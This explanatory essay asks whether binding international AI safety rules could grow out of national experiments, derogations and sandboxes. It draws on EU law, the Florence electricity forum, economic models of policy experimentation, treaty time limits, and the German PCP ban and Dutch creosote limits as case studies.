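# Building international AI safety rules from national experiments and derogations

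## What does it mean to build common rules out of national experiments?

Experimentalist governance is a way of making rules in which several governments set provisional common goals, pursue them each in its own way, compare the results, and then revise the goals and the rules. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed the theory, largely from the practice of the European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries with common law-making institutions. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to apply it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argued that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, is more likely to influence other countries through mutual learning than by becoming the world's standard. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the same law as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning", and as less stable for that reason.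 A more ambitious idea building on this work is that binding international rules on AI safety might grow out of national ones, without a grand treaty at the start.

In its simplest form, the proposal is that countries adopt different rules for the same danger, officials compare the results, and the rule that worked best becomes binding on everyone. Suppose three countries worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One requires developers to report serious incidents within three days, another requires an outside test before release, and the third relies on promises that developers publish. After two years the governments compare their records and find that the outside tests caught faults that came to light too late through incident reports. They then sign an agreement that makes testing compulsory in all three countries.

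Real cases are messier than this imagined one. The three countries must measure the same things to compare their results, and they must agree on the goal to judge which rule worked best. Someone must also have the power to turn the finding into an obligation, even for a country whose own rule did worse.

Diplomats more often start with a common text, which states negotiate and ratify before bringing national law into line with it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, did this with its framework convention on AI. Every country that joins a treaty knows its obligations from the outset, but agreement is hard to reach. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, point out that many parties with sharply different views may fail to agree even on broad goals, and that one powerful state can block a solution although it cannot impose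 its own. AI diplomacy has already run into this difficulty. As Crum recounts, China and all the EU countries supported the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

A jurisdiction with a large market can also set the rule alone. Firms that want to sell there comply, and other governments copy the text. When the jurisdiction is the EU, writers call this the Brussels effect. Setting rules this way is quicker than negotiating a treaty, but the world then relies on one jurisdiction's guess, with no rival rule to compare it with. Experiment makes most sense under *strategic uncertainty*, when the actors do not know which policy would achieve their goals and so cannot simply bargain for a favourite. Sabel and Zeitlin describe seven routes, including treaty-making, by which an experimental cross-border regime can emerge.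 The route closest to the AI proposal is the one in which separate jurisdictions come to similar solutions in practice and only later write an explicit common regime. Their main example was data privacy, where they wrote in 2011 that this could happen.

### Ways of departing from a common rule

A *derogation* is legal permission for a country or firm to depart from a common rule, usually with conditions and often for a limited time. For example, if the EU sets a limit for a workplace chemical and one country gets permission to keep its own tighter limit, that country has a derogation.

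An *opt-out* is a standing right not to apply a common rule, with no duty to test anything or report results. Ireland, for instance, stays outside the Schengen agreement, under which most EU countries dropped checks at their shared borders. According to *Opting out*, an entry on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law portal, such rights exist to avoid "an overall stalemate". They help the other countries adopt a rule, but produce evidence about it only by accident.

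A *pilot regime* is a rule that authorities try for a limited time, place or group before deciding whether to apply it generally. Verfassungsblog's *The 28th Regime* (2025) proposes one in which willing EU countries would trial simplified company rules and measure them against common indicators.

In a *regulatory sandbox*, firms develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, sometimes with relief from certain rules or fines. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines relaxed its usual requirements to let two telecom companies try out mobile money while it watched closely. The legal basis is often an experimentation clause, which lets the authorities who enforce a law apply it flexibly, case by case, to something new. A sandbox tests the product, whereas a pilot regime tests the rule. Anything the regulator learns about the rule from a sandbox is a by-product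 and may go unrecorded.

*Consolidation* is the step that turns the results of separate national experiments into a common binding rule. In the imagined case above, it happens when the three governments make outside testing compulsory.

Whether a derogation is stricter or looser than the common rule matters as much as its legal form. If the common rule requires only incident reports and one country requires outside tests, other countries can see whether the tests find anything and what they cost. If the tests turn out not to be worthwhile, firms in that country bear most of the cost. A looser derogation can test whether the protection was worth having, but the people the rule protected bear the risk. Some rules deserve that test, but it works only if someone counts the harms with and without the exemption. Otherwise, the exemption saves someone the cost of complying without showing whether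 the rule was needed.

The word "sandbox" leaves open whether an experiment loosens or tightens the rules. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the national governments meet, insisted in its *Council Conclusions on Regulatory Sandboxes and Experimentation Clauses* (2020) that experiments respect existing levels of protection. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed common principles for sandboxes under which firms can receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the principles also call for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm, and for guidance on collecting and analysing results.

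### How EU law binds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council adopt them together. In most fields the Council decides by a qualified majority, so a government can be outvoted and still have to comply.

Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) sets out which EU acts are binding and on whom. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose the form and methods. A decision binds those it is addressed to. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

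EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* explains that a regulation takes effect without a national statute and that people can invoke it before their national courts. It overrides any national law that conflicts with it. A directive requires each country to pass its own law to achieve the result, generally within two years, so the law may differ in each of the 27 countries. Directives therefore leave more room for experiment than regulations.

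When a country fails to pass the law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the case can end in fines. Under certain conditions, a person can also rely on a clear and unconditional provision against a state that has not carried it out, or claim compensation from that state, according to EUR-Lex's *European Union directives*. But national regulators such as telecom authorities, environment agencies and data-protection offices do most of the daily enforcement, and their budgets and habits differ. States can also fail to carry out binding duties. When EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to give member states another year, until August 2027, to set up the AI sandboxes they were required to have, only one of the 27 had one in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

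Whether a country may protect more than the common rule requires depends first on how lawmakers drafted the rule. Under minimum harmonisation, an EU directive sets the least protection required, and any country may exceed it without permission. Under maximum harmonisation, the directive also sets the most protection allowed, and a country that wants stricter rules needs a derogation. The terms for derogations are in Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, which covers laws for the EU's internal market.

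A country that wants to keep an existing law must notify the Commission and justify the law by a major need, such as public health, or by protection of the environment or the workplace. To introduce a new law, it must meet a stricter test, presenting new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and showing that it faces a specific problem that arose after the common rule was adopted. The Commission has six months to approve or reject the law, which it can extend by up to six more in complex cases that pose no danger to health. It checks for arbitrary discrimination, disguised trade barriers and obstacles to the internal market. If it does not decide by the deadline, the national law stands.

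Paragraph 7 of the article matters most for learning from experiments. Once the Commission has authorised a departure, it must immediately examine whether to propose a change to the common rule. This connects one country's stricter derogation to everyone's law, but only loosely, because the Commission has no duty to propose a change. The conditions also conflict, since evidence of a problem peculiar to one country makes a poor case for changing the law in the other 26.

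### Law, voluntary standards and the ground between

The sandbox principles of December 2026 are a recommendation, so governments are not legally bound to follow them. The Commission had wanted a common framework because sandboxes already existed in some areas of EU law without a common approach, and the experiments had diverged. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as more than administrative coordination, calling it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That may prove right, but making the principles binding would require a further legal act.

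Technical standards need the same care. A voluntary standard is a specification that firms follow because buyers or partners expect it, not because the law requires it. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainably managed forests, began in the early 1990s after attempts to negotiate an international forestry convention failed. Sabel and Zeitlin note that governments later supported it and its main rival through their own purchasing, which gave firms a commercial reason to follow the standards without making them law.

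A standard can gain legal weight without any change to its wording. A statute may make compliance compulsory. It may accept compliance as proof that a firm has met a broader legal duty, while leaving the firm free to prove this another way. Or it may only require officials to take the standard into account, as World Trade Organization rules do when a country restricts imports to protect health or the environment. California's leafy-greens agreement, a food-safety scheme for salad producers, is a partial example. It began as a private arrangement and gained national standing when US courts and a 2010 federal food-safety statute recognised it. An AI testing standard could gain legal weight in the same way, so readers would need to check the laws that refer to it to find out whether it is binding.

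### The European record as a test

The EU has used the experimental method for longer and in more fields than any other group of countries. *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) finds it in telecommunications, energy, drug authorisation, environmental protection, food safety, employment policy and pensions, among others. The record is useful because the results varied. In some fields, comparing national practices routinely led to revised directives and regulations, while in others it changed how national administrations behaved but not EU law. Sabel and Zeitlin also advocate the EU's approach, calling its innovations "surprisingly effective" and treating it as a model for global governance, so their account of any one field needs checking against what happened there.

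The main limit of the EU as a guide is that it has a legislature and a court, which the world lacks. When comparison in Europe points to a better rule, the Commission can propose it, a majority can adopt it over a minority's objections, and judges can enforce it. A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join. Sabel and Zeitlin thought the method well suited to places with no overarching sovereign because it leaves each country room to act, but they conceded that many of the global regimes they described were young and that it was unclear how well they would work. Europe's successes are therefore less encouraging for AI than they seem, since its institutions may have produced the results credited to the method. Its failures are more informative, because countries without a common parliament and court should expect at least as much trouble turning their experiments into a rule as countries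 that have them.

Three questions apply to each European case, and to the AI experiments now running.

1. Did a common binding rule result? A regulation, a directive or a treaty obligation counts, and a recommendation or a shared set of indicators does not, however useful it may be.
2. Who steered it? *Capture* means that the regulated industry steers a rule, a pilot or a regulator toward its own interest, and firms usually know more about their products than the officials who judge the results.
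3. Did national practice converge? *Divergence* is lasting difference that comparison and review do not reduce, and Crum expects it wherever the circumstances of countries differ structurally.

Common legal requirements don't guarantee common practice. One directive can require the same result from 27 countries, and each can enforce it differently. Regulators can also settle on a single practice that no law requires.

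## How is a national experiment supposed to become a common rule?

In Sabel and Zeitlin's account, governments develop a common rule from national practice by repeating four steps: setting a goal, pursuing it separately, comparing results and revising. National governments and central institutions together choose a goal, such as a single European electricity grid, and agree how to measure progress toward it. Each country may propose changes where the common rules fit it badly. In return for its freedom, it regularly reports its results, which officials from other countries compare with their own. Governments then revise the goals, measures and procedures.

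Governments can write the broad goal into a directive before any experiments begin, or they can legislate once a comparison of the experiments has produced an answer. The simplest version of the AI proposal relies on the second approach, called consolidation.

The process depends mostly on reporting. A supervisor can enforce a settled rule by checking whether officials followed it, but an experimental rule may itself be wrong, so checking compliance is not enough. Sabel and Zeitlin want officials to justify their choices to colleagues abroad who face the same problem and know enough to recognise a bad excuse, an arrangement they call *dynamic accountability*. A national authority has to show how it weighed the effects of its decision on others, explain its reasons, and face a court challenge or a review by its peers.

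Practice can fall well short of this. In 1994 the EU set up an agency in Bilbao to pool national information on safety at work, but few people used the reports it received to make comparisons. Sabel and Zeitlin cite a study by Smismans in which an interviewee said that national representatives mainly wanted the agency to portray their own country correctly and were "hardly interested in the reports of the other Member States". Many governments also gave the agency's national contact offices too few resources to answer its requests.

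### When the cycle can work

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions. The actors must face strategic uncertainty, and each must be too weak to impose its preferred solution without considering the others. Later writers added that the countries should differ enough to make a uniform rule awkward, but depend on each other enough to need a joint solution.

A programme of the international financial institutions shows what happens without uncertainty about the solution. It asked poor countries to draw up their own strategies against poverty, so on paper it had the whole cycle. *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (Rangoni and Zeitlin, 2021) recounts other scholars' finding that officials at the centre were convinced they already knew the solution and took little interest in what countries had to say. The countries knew this and took part only as a formality.

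Even under uncertainty, a government that dislikes where the comparison is heading can stall or send in flattering figures. Sabel and Zeitlin's remedy is a *penalty default*, an outcome bad enough for every party that the threat of it makes them negotiate and report truthfully.

The idea comes from contract law. When a contract doesn't cover something, courts usually apply the term that most parties would have chosen. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a less popular term can work better if it forces someone to reveal information. Suppose a seller who fails to deliver owes compensation only for losses it could have foreseen. A buyer with an unusual amount at stake then has a reason to say so before signing, and the two can bargain over the real risk. In regulation, firms and national authorities hold the information. If a court or central authority can threaten them all with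 something worse than any likely compromise, they have a reason to share it.

A penalty default differs from an ordinary threat to legislate because the authority has no workable rule of its own. A government that threatens to legislate usually has a tolerable law in mind, so employers and unions can compare that law with the deal they are negotiating and bargain for something a little better. Political scientists call this bargaining in the *shadow of hierarchy*. Under a penalty default, the parties can't calculate how badly an unworkable rule would hurt them and don't want to find out, which Sabel and Zeitlin argue is why the threat is effective.

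The obvious weakness of such a threat is credibility, because an authority that imposes an unworkable rule must live with it too. It's also hard to tell from outside whether a threat has worked. European drug regulators who refuse to accept another country's approval of a medicine can face binding arbitration, but by 2007 very few cases had got that far. Sabel and Zeitlin report two explanations. Kelemen thought the threat alone had led countries to accept each other's approvals, while Feick found that companies often withdrew their applications when a country objected, to avoid delay and a possible defeat. If Feick is right, the threat led to withdrawn applications at least as often as to agreement.

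### Electricity, from Florence to a binding code

European electricity is the best example of the cycle, because researchers have followed it from the first informal meetings to detailed binding law. In the mid-1990s most national markets were closed to each other. An EU directive began to open them in 1996, but two questions about the lines between countries soon got in the way: who pays a grid operator for carrying power that only passes through its country, and who gets to use a line when traders want to send more power than it can carry.

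In 1998 the Commission began convening regulators, ministries, grid operators, traders, large consumers and academics in Florence twice a year. The Florence Forum could not make law. Its members compared what their countries were doing and looked for an arrangement they could all accept.

They agreed to replace transit fees with a scheme that compensates grid operators for hosting flows from abroad. Agreeing on the money was harder, because countries that hosted a lot of foreign power wanted to recover their costs, while trading countries wanted to keep those costs low. The talks stalled until the Commission proposed legislation in 2001. The resulting 2003 regulation largely copied the forum's voluntary agreement into law.

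Most countries allocated access administratively, by serving traders in order of arrival, sharing out capacity in proportion, or honouring old long-term contracts. The Commission, the traders' federation, Britain, Spain and the Nordic countries wanted auctions. France, Italy and especially Germany resisted, because the old methods gave their big incumbent companies privileges. The forum studied the auctions being set up on the Spanish-French border, and in 2000 even the German government and companies agreed that auctions were the right approach. The 2003 regulation made the principle binding.

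Good arguments alone do not explain this outcome. Sabel and Zeitlin, drawing on the political scientist Burkhard Eberlein, note that the Commission periodically reminded the forum of its powers under competition law. A company that blocked agreement risked an antitrust case that would leave it worse off than a compromise would. Competition law is a good example of a penalty default because it works case by case and after the event, so it could not have produced a pricing scheme. But the German companies were watching both the Spanish border and the Commission's lawyers, and nobody can say which persuaded them.

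The later rounds are stronger evidence, because more of the persuasion came from the trials themselves. Once everyone accepted auctions, they had to choose between two kinds. In an *explicit* auction, a trader buys the right to use the line separately from the electricity. In an *implicit* auction, the trader buys both together, which is more efficient in principle but requires national markets to work in similar ways. Explicit auctions dominated in the early 2000s, and generators' and traders' associations preferred them. The Commission then organised regional groups to try out solutions voluntarily. France, Belgium and the Netherlands linked their markets through implicit auctions, other regions drew up similar plans, and by 2007 implicit auctions were the agreed target. Eurelectric, the generators' and suppliers' association, publicly reversed its position.

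The regions then had to be linked. Under *volume coupling*, a common calculation sets how much power crosses each border, while national exchanges still set their own prices. Under *price coupling*, one algorithm sets all flows and prices at once. Germany favoured volume coupling, and the Nordic countries favoured price coupling, which they already used. A German-Danish trial of volume coupling twice failed to launch, and when it finally ran, its results made no economic sense. An expert group recommended price coupling in 2009, the forum endorsed it, and a 2015 regulation made it binding. The EU's energy agency estimates the benefit at about €1 billion a year.

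The method took seventeen years to get from the first forum to that regulation, even with a legislature ready to act at each stage. The failed trial was also convenient because it hurt no one, though it used up money and time, and its result was clear enough that Germany could not easily defend it.

### Does the experimenting stop once there is a law?

Eberlein thought the forum would gradually matter less. He saw it as most useful at the start, when nobody understood the technical problems and officials depended heavily on industry's expertise. As solutions emerged and entered the law, the actors could see more clearly who would win and lose, and they began to fight over their shares. He expected codified legislation and competition law to take over more of the forum's role. He thought experimentation would continue as new problems arose, but that the actors would have a clearer idea of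 where to look for solutions.

Rangoni and Zeitlin drew four possible pathways from this disagreement. In *reversion to hierarchy*, a successful experiment reduces the uncertainty that made it attractive, and officials go back to enforcing uniform rules. In *stumbling back*, officials return to uniform rules too early, discover unforeseen problems and have to start experimenting again. In *nested experimentalism*, each solution becomes the starting point for a narrower question, as happened with auctions. In the most ambitious pathway, the actors decide that uncertainty is permanent in their field and build standing institutions to keep reviewing everything.

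Rangoni and Zeitlin then traced electricity policy from the 1990s to 2019, using official documents and 25 interviews. They found no return to hierarchy, a clear case of nesting in the rules on grid access, and, since 2009, an attempt at the standing arrangement. An agency of national energy regulators now drafts guidelines, and the association of grid operators turns them into detailed *network codes*. The Commission submits the codes to a committee of member states, whose approval makes them binding. Anyone with an interest can propose an amendment, and the agency must monitor how each code works. They conclude that experimentation in this sector reinforced itself, but add that one case can't show that it always does.

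The grid-access case supports Rangoni and Zeitlin well. The 2003 regulation required the Commission to report on experience within three years, the auction rules became steadily more specific, and trials shaped each revision. The evidence from payments between grid operators is thinner. The energy agency recommended a new framework in 2013, but the Commission had not acted on it when Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote. They explain that the scheme works reasonably well and moves only about €200 million a year, a small sum in this industry, so officials turned to more urgent problems. That may be right, but a reader who sided with Eberlein could answer that review clauses are easy to write and should be judged by whether they lead to changes in the rules.

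The same doubt applies to the standing institutions, which by 2019 had produced discussions and guidance on how to amend the network codes but no amendments. The agency's director explained that the codes were still new and that it would be unwise to rush. The electricity case shows that the search for a better rule can continue after one becomes law, but not yet that a permanent system of review keeps improving the law.

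Zeitlin helped create the theory he was testing here. In *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis* (2016), he argued that the EU still worked as the theory describes in many important fields after the euro crisis.

### Why would a country pay for the test?

This process depends on countries being willing to experiment, and often they would rather let a neighbour do it. Suppose a test of some safety rule costs 6 and produces knowledge worth 5 to each of two countries. Together they would gain 10 for an outlay of 6, but a country that paid for the test alone would lose 1, so each waits for the other and nobody runs the test.

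Now suppose that the tester's law may become the common rule, and that this would be worth another 3 to the tester, because its firms and officials would have nothing to change. If that outcome is certain, the tester gains 8 at a cost of 6, so the test goes ahead. The test is still worthwhile if the chance is better than one in three. The other country also comes out ahead if adapting to the tester's law costs it less than the 5 it gains.

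The prospect of consolidation can therefore produce experiments that would not otherwise happen. Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015) works out when this holds. It starts from a 1932 remark by the American judge Louis Brandeis, who praised federal systems because a single state may "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. Brandeis didn't explain why a state would bother to experiment, or why its results would be useful to anyone else.

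In the model, two countries each have a favourite rule on a line that runs, say, from light to strict. Each country chooses a rule, then decides whether to pay for a test of it. If the test succeeds, that rule becomes worth 1 more to any country that adopts it. Finally, each country keeps its own rule or copies the other's, and it loses more the further the adopted rule lies from its favourite.

In one of their numerical examples, a test costs 1/4 and succeeds one time in three, and the loss from an ill-fitting rule is the square of its distance from the country's preferred rule. A country on its own would run the test, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 is worth 1/3, which is more than 1/4. If a neighbour with the same preferences is already testing, the country's own success matters only when the neighbour fails. The chance that the country succeeds and the neighbour fails is 1/3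 × 2/3, or 2/9, which is less than 1/4, so the country skips the test and copies its neighbour.

Each country wants the other to experiment too, so it deliberately tests a rule that the other will not want to copy, even if that means moving away from its own favourite. But their results would be most useful to each other if the two rules were close. Callander and Harstad's remedy is a weak central authority that cannot order tests but, once the results are in, picks one of the two rules and imposes it on both countries. The table applies Callander and Harstad's formulas to two countries whose favourite rules lie 0.3 apart.

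| Arrangement | Distance between the tested rules | Expected net gain for each country |
|---|---|---|
| The best outcome for both together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each country decides for itself throughout | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Each decides at first, then one rule binds both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Later harmonisation brings the experiments closer together and recovers about a quarter of the lost benefit. Countries then test out of fear as much as ambition, because one that doesn't test may end up under its neighbour's rule, perhaps even one that failed. Callander and Harstad compare this to a tournament in which the loser must live under the winner's law. They note that the United States and the EU both began with dispersed authority and centralised later.

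In the model, harmonising later helps only if a test is more likely to fail than succeed, because otherwise a country can expect the authority to override even its own successful test too often. The countries must also be fairly similar. In the example, the advantage disappears once their preferred policies are more than about 0.35 apart. This is a narrower claim than Callander's statement, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), that guidance from the centre was necessary "to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation".

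The number of countries matters even more. In the version with many members, leaving every country free is always better than harmonising later once the number of countries reaches one divided by the chance that a test succeeds. If that chance is one in three, later harmonisation cannot help a group of three or more countries. In a group the size of the EU, it could help only if the chance were below 4 per cent. With more neighbours, somebody else is more likely to succeed, so it is less worthwhile for a country to try.

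Two extensions weaken this result. If countries gain enough from having the same rule, as electricity traders do, harmonising is worthwhile anyway. And if a country that copies a successful rule pays the one that tested it, the right payment produces the best outcome with no central authority. In the example above, a payment of 2 from the second country would be enough, because the tester would receive 7 for the 6 it spends and the second country would still gain 3.

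For AI rules, the payment looks more promising than the tournament, because sovereign governments can agree to share the cost of testing. The tournament works only if countries believe from the start that some authority will impose the winning rule on the loser. In the model, everyone can also see whether an experiment succeeded. That was nearly true of the German-Danish trial, but it is far from true of many safety rules.

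### Agreements that expire

States that cannot outvote each other can still bind themselves for a limited time. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this choice for two risk-averse states that expect to gain from an agreement but can learn how the gains will divide only by living under it. Negotiating is costly, and so is breaking a promise. The states can sign once for the whole period, or sign for part of it and then renegotiate the division of the gains in light of experience.

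The more uncertain the parties are about how the agreement will work, the more attractive a short first term becomes. Noise, by which Koremenos means changes in outcomes that have nothing to do with the agreement, makes a short term less attractive, because a time limit is useful only if the parties will know more when it runs out. Suppose accidents fall by a third after two countries agree to inspect a dangerous product. If the product was improving anyway, the countries have learned little about inspections, and a second round of negotiation would take effort without giving them much basis for deciding who should give way.

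Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons, promises them help with peaceful nuclear energy, and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to seek progress on arms control. Its initial term was 25 years. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the United States' European allies insisted on the limit because they feared for their security and economies. Members met every few years to review how the treaty was working, and some of the fears faded. It became clear, for instance, that the treaty would not obstruct European integration. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

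The deadline also gave dissatisfied members some leverage. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* describes how some developing countries, which objected to the division between nuclear haves and have-nots, asserted before 1995 that the treaty would expire automatically. After the extension they could no longer use that threat. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, though *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, judges the treaty itself resilient.

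One well-chosen treaty is weak evidence, so Koremenos later tested the argument on a random sample of agreements across the main fields of international relations. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* she found that states do use fixed terms more when they face greater uncertainty and are more averse to risk. This is good evidence about how states write agreements, but it doesn't show that time limits lead to better rules. Experience persuaded the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, to keep its text permanently, not to improve it. They had also all been living under the same treaty, so they had no rival national rules to compare. A fixed term would help most with AI if it let hesitant countries join while trying different ways to meet the same obligation.

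### Old governance under a new name?

Several political scientists doubted that Sabel and Zeitlin had found anything distinctive. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, Börzel (2012) asked how the concept differed from existing ones, how common the practice was compared with other forms of EU government, how it affected policy, and whether it eased or worsened the EU's lack of democratic control. Fossum (2012) was friendlier in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*. He thought the idea useful for describing policy in large and varied political systems, but he questioned its relation to hierarchy and argued that judging its democratic value required more attention to elected representatives.

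Sabel and Zeitlin have a case that the experimental cycle is new, because the goals themselves can be revised. The usual theory of delegation assumes that a superior knows what it wants and struggles to make its agents do it. In the experimental cycle, the superior is unsure of its own goals and may learn from an agent who departs from instructions. The practice has older roots, however, which Sabel and Zeitlin themselves trace to the expert committees that member states created to supervise the Commission. These committees began by policing the Commission's proposals and came to help write them.

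How common this cycle is depends heavily on how it is defined. Sabel and Zeitlin define it by four functions that many kinds of institution can perform, including a forum, an agency or a legal duty to report, so examples are easy to find. In 2007 they acknowledged that they were describing institutions as their designers intended them, and that the evidence did not allow a full assessment of results. The workplace agency in Bilbao and the Florence Forum both formally qualify, but only the forum's members changed their minds because of each other's experience.

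For a world without a central government, the most important objection is that this process depends on hierarchy. Sabel and Zeitlin answered their critics in the same journal in 2012, and Rangoni and Zeitlin restate the position. Penalty defaults in the EU often do come from court judgments or threatened Commission decisions. These oblige governments and companies to find a solution compatible with European law but don't dictate which one, so on this view official power starts the search but cannot replace it.

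Europe's electricity market supports only part of this account. No official in Brussels could have designed price coupling in 1998, and the trials settled a dispute that neither side could have settled by argument. But talks on payments between grid operators progressed only after the Commission proposed a law. The 2003 regulation let a committee impose binding rules by qualified majority if the forum deadlocked. That looks much more like the ordinary shadow of hierarchy than like a threat of something unworkable. After the first review of bidding zones, the areas within which traders can buy electricity freely, produced little, lawmakers in 2019 gave the Commission and the EU energy agency authority to decide when national governments or regulators could not agree.

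So the EU used experiments to discover the rule and hierarchy to make it common. Sovereign states would need some other source of pressure to adopt a common rule. Rangoni and Zeitlin note that private groups can sometimes supply it, for example by organising a boycott of products that don't conform. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Both methods make it costly not to take part, and neither requires anyone to know the right rule in advance.

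## What became of national derogations and pilots in environmental policy?

Comparisons of national environmental rules have often begun by accident, when the EU adopted a common rule and one country wanted to keep a stricter law it already had. The country can request a derogation to do so. After such requests over a wood preservative, a tar oil and the nitrites in cured meat, the EU tightened its rules for everyone, in each case at least nine years after the first national law.

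### From a national notice to a common rule

The procedure in Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* begins when a government sends the Commission its law and the grounds for it. The Commission then asks the other member states for their views. Paragraph 4 covers laws that a country wants to keep, and paragraph 5 sets a stricter test for new ones. Paragraph 6 governs the Commission's decision, and paragraph 7 covers the review of the common rule after an approval.

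Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to check whether the national law obstructs the internal market. Every stricter national law does so to some degree, so a literal reading would rule out every request. *Commission Decision 1999/832/EC* (1999) therefore interprets an obstacle as an effect on trade that is disproportionate to the law's aim.

The six-month deadline for a decision dates from May 1999. Before then, the Commission could take years over a request and pay for its own research. It now normally judges only the evidence the country sends, and the country has to prove its case. The deadline protects governments from delay but leaves the Commission less time to find out whether the national rule works.

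### The German ban on PCP

Pentachlorophenol, or PCP, is a toxic chemical that industry used to preserve timber and heavy textiles. It contains traces of dioxins, some of which cause cancer. Germany had been Europe's biggest producer. From 1984, more than 3,000 people filed complaints in Frankfurt about treated wood in homes.

In 1987 the German government told the Commission that it planned to limit pentachlorophenol (PCP) in wood treatments to 0.5 per cent. The Commission replied that it was preparing a directive and asked Germany to wait a year. Germany waited two years, then in December 1989 banned preparations with more than 0.01 per cent PCP and treated products with more than 5 milligrams per kilogram. The directive followed in March 1991, with a limit of 0.1 per cent and exemptions for industrial treatment of wood and textiles. Four governments, including Germany's, voted against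 it.

Germany notified its ban that August. Greece, Italy and France objected, and Italy feared for its leather exports. The Commission approved the ban in December 1992, and France challenged the approval. The European Court of Justice annulled it in *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1994) because the Commission had described the German law and declared it compatible with the treaty without explaining why. The court added that a country may not apply stricter rules of this kind until the Commission has approved them.

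The Commission then asked a Swedish environmental chemist for a report and approved the ban again in September 1994, this time with reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 94/783/EC* (1994) could draw on nearly five years of results, because Germany had applied the ban since 1989. PCP in most German rivers had dropped below the concentration that kills some aquatic organisms, and dioxin levels in breast milk had begun to fall. The timber trade had carried on as before, because firms treated wood with other products.

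Germany's PCP ban was a weak experiment. The country was also cutting dioxins from incinerators and sewage sludge, and its makers of wood preservatives had stopped using PCP in 1985, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the ban. There was better evidence that firms could manage without PCP, which countered governments' warnings about lost trade.

The Commission promised in the same decision to consider an EU-wide ban by the end of the year. Nearly five years passed before the European Commission's *Commission Directive 1999/51/EC* (1999) removed the general exemptions for treating wood and textiles. France, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom could keep them in a narrower form until the end of 2008, so the old common rule became a temporary derogation that was looser than the new rule. The 0.1 per cent limit stayed, and the EU had no trace limit like Germany's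 until December 2020, when the Commission set one of 5 milligrams per kilogram. Germany had set the same figure in 1989, but the reasons given in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/277* (2021) are wood recycling and easier enforcement, with no mention of Germany, so the match may be a coincidence.

Germany had help from Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995 with four-year exemptions from some of its chemical rules. The EU had agreed to review those rules. Few firms had a reason to fight a ban, because the last producer in the EU had stopped in 1992 and imports came to no more than 1,200 tonnes a year. The frontier AI industry, by contrast, is large and still growing.

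### The Dutch limits on creosote

Creosote is an oil distilled from coal tar that protects railway sleepers, poles and timber along river banks. Regulators judge its danger by how much benzo-a-pyrene it contains, one of several cancer-causing compounds in the oil. In March 1992 the Netherlands set a limit of 50 parts per million for all uses. The EU directive of December 1994 set the same general limit but allowed ten times as much benzo-a-pyrene in creosote for industrial use. The Netherlands voted against the directive, announced in the minutes that it would seek a derogation, and requested one in March 1995. Germany, Sweden and Denmark made similar requests.

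Five governments commented in support of the Dutch request, and Ireland and the United Kingdom opposed it. The British pointed out that negotiators had already heard and rejected the Dutch arguments. They also complained that the Dutch had shown creosote to be hazardous without assessing the risk from the uses the directive permitted.

The Commission took four years and seven months to decide, and for much of that time it had no conclusive evidence on cancer. When the member states agreed the directive, they had promised to review it after an industry-initiated experiment on mice. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute put diluted creosote on the animals' skin twice a week for 78 weeks, using one product with 10 parts per million of benzo-a-pyrene and another with 275. A company that supplied the creosote sponsored the study, which nevertheless found that tumours increased in proportion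 to the dose and that the creosote was about five times as potent as its benzo-a-pyrene content suggested.

The EU's scientific committee concluded that creosote posed a cancer risk even when it contained less than the limit of 50 parts per million of benzo-a-pyrene. For a child who played on treated wood every day for ten years, it estimated a lifetime risk of about 2.7 in 100,000. The World Health Organization proposes 1 in 100,000 as acceptable for such substances in drinking water. The committee stressed that nobody had measured the children's exposure, and that people take in far more benzo-a-pyrene from food.

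The European Commission approved the Dutch limit on 26 October 1999 and reported that it was already examining the common rule, as paragraph 7 requires. Exactly two years later it adopted *Commission Directive 2001/90/EC* (2001), which extended the limit of 50 parts per million to industrial creosote and banned sales to consumers. Countries had to apply it by June 2003, eleven years after the Dutch acted.

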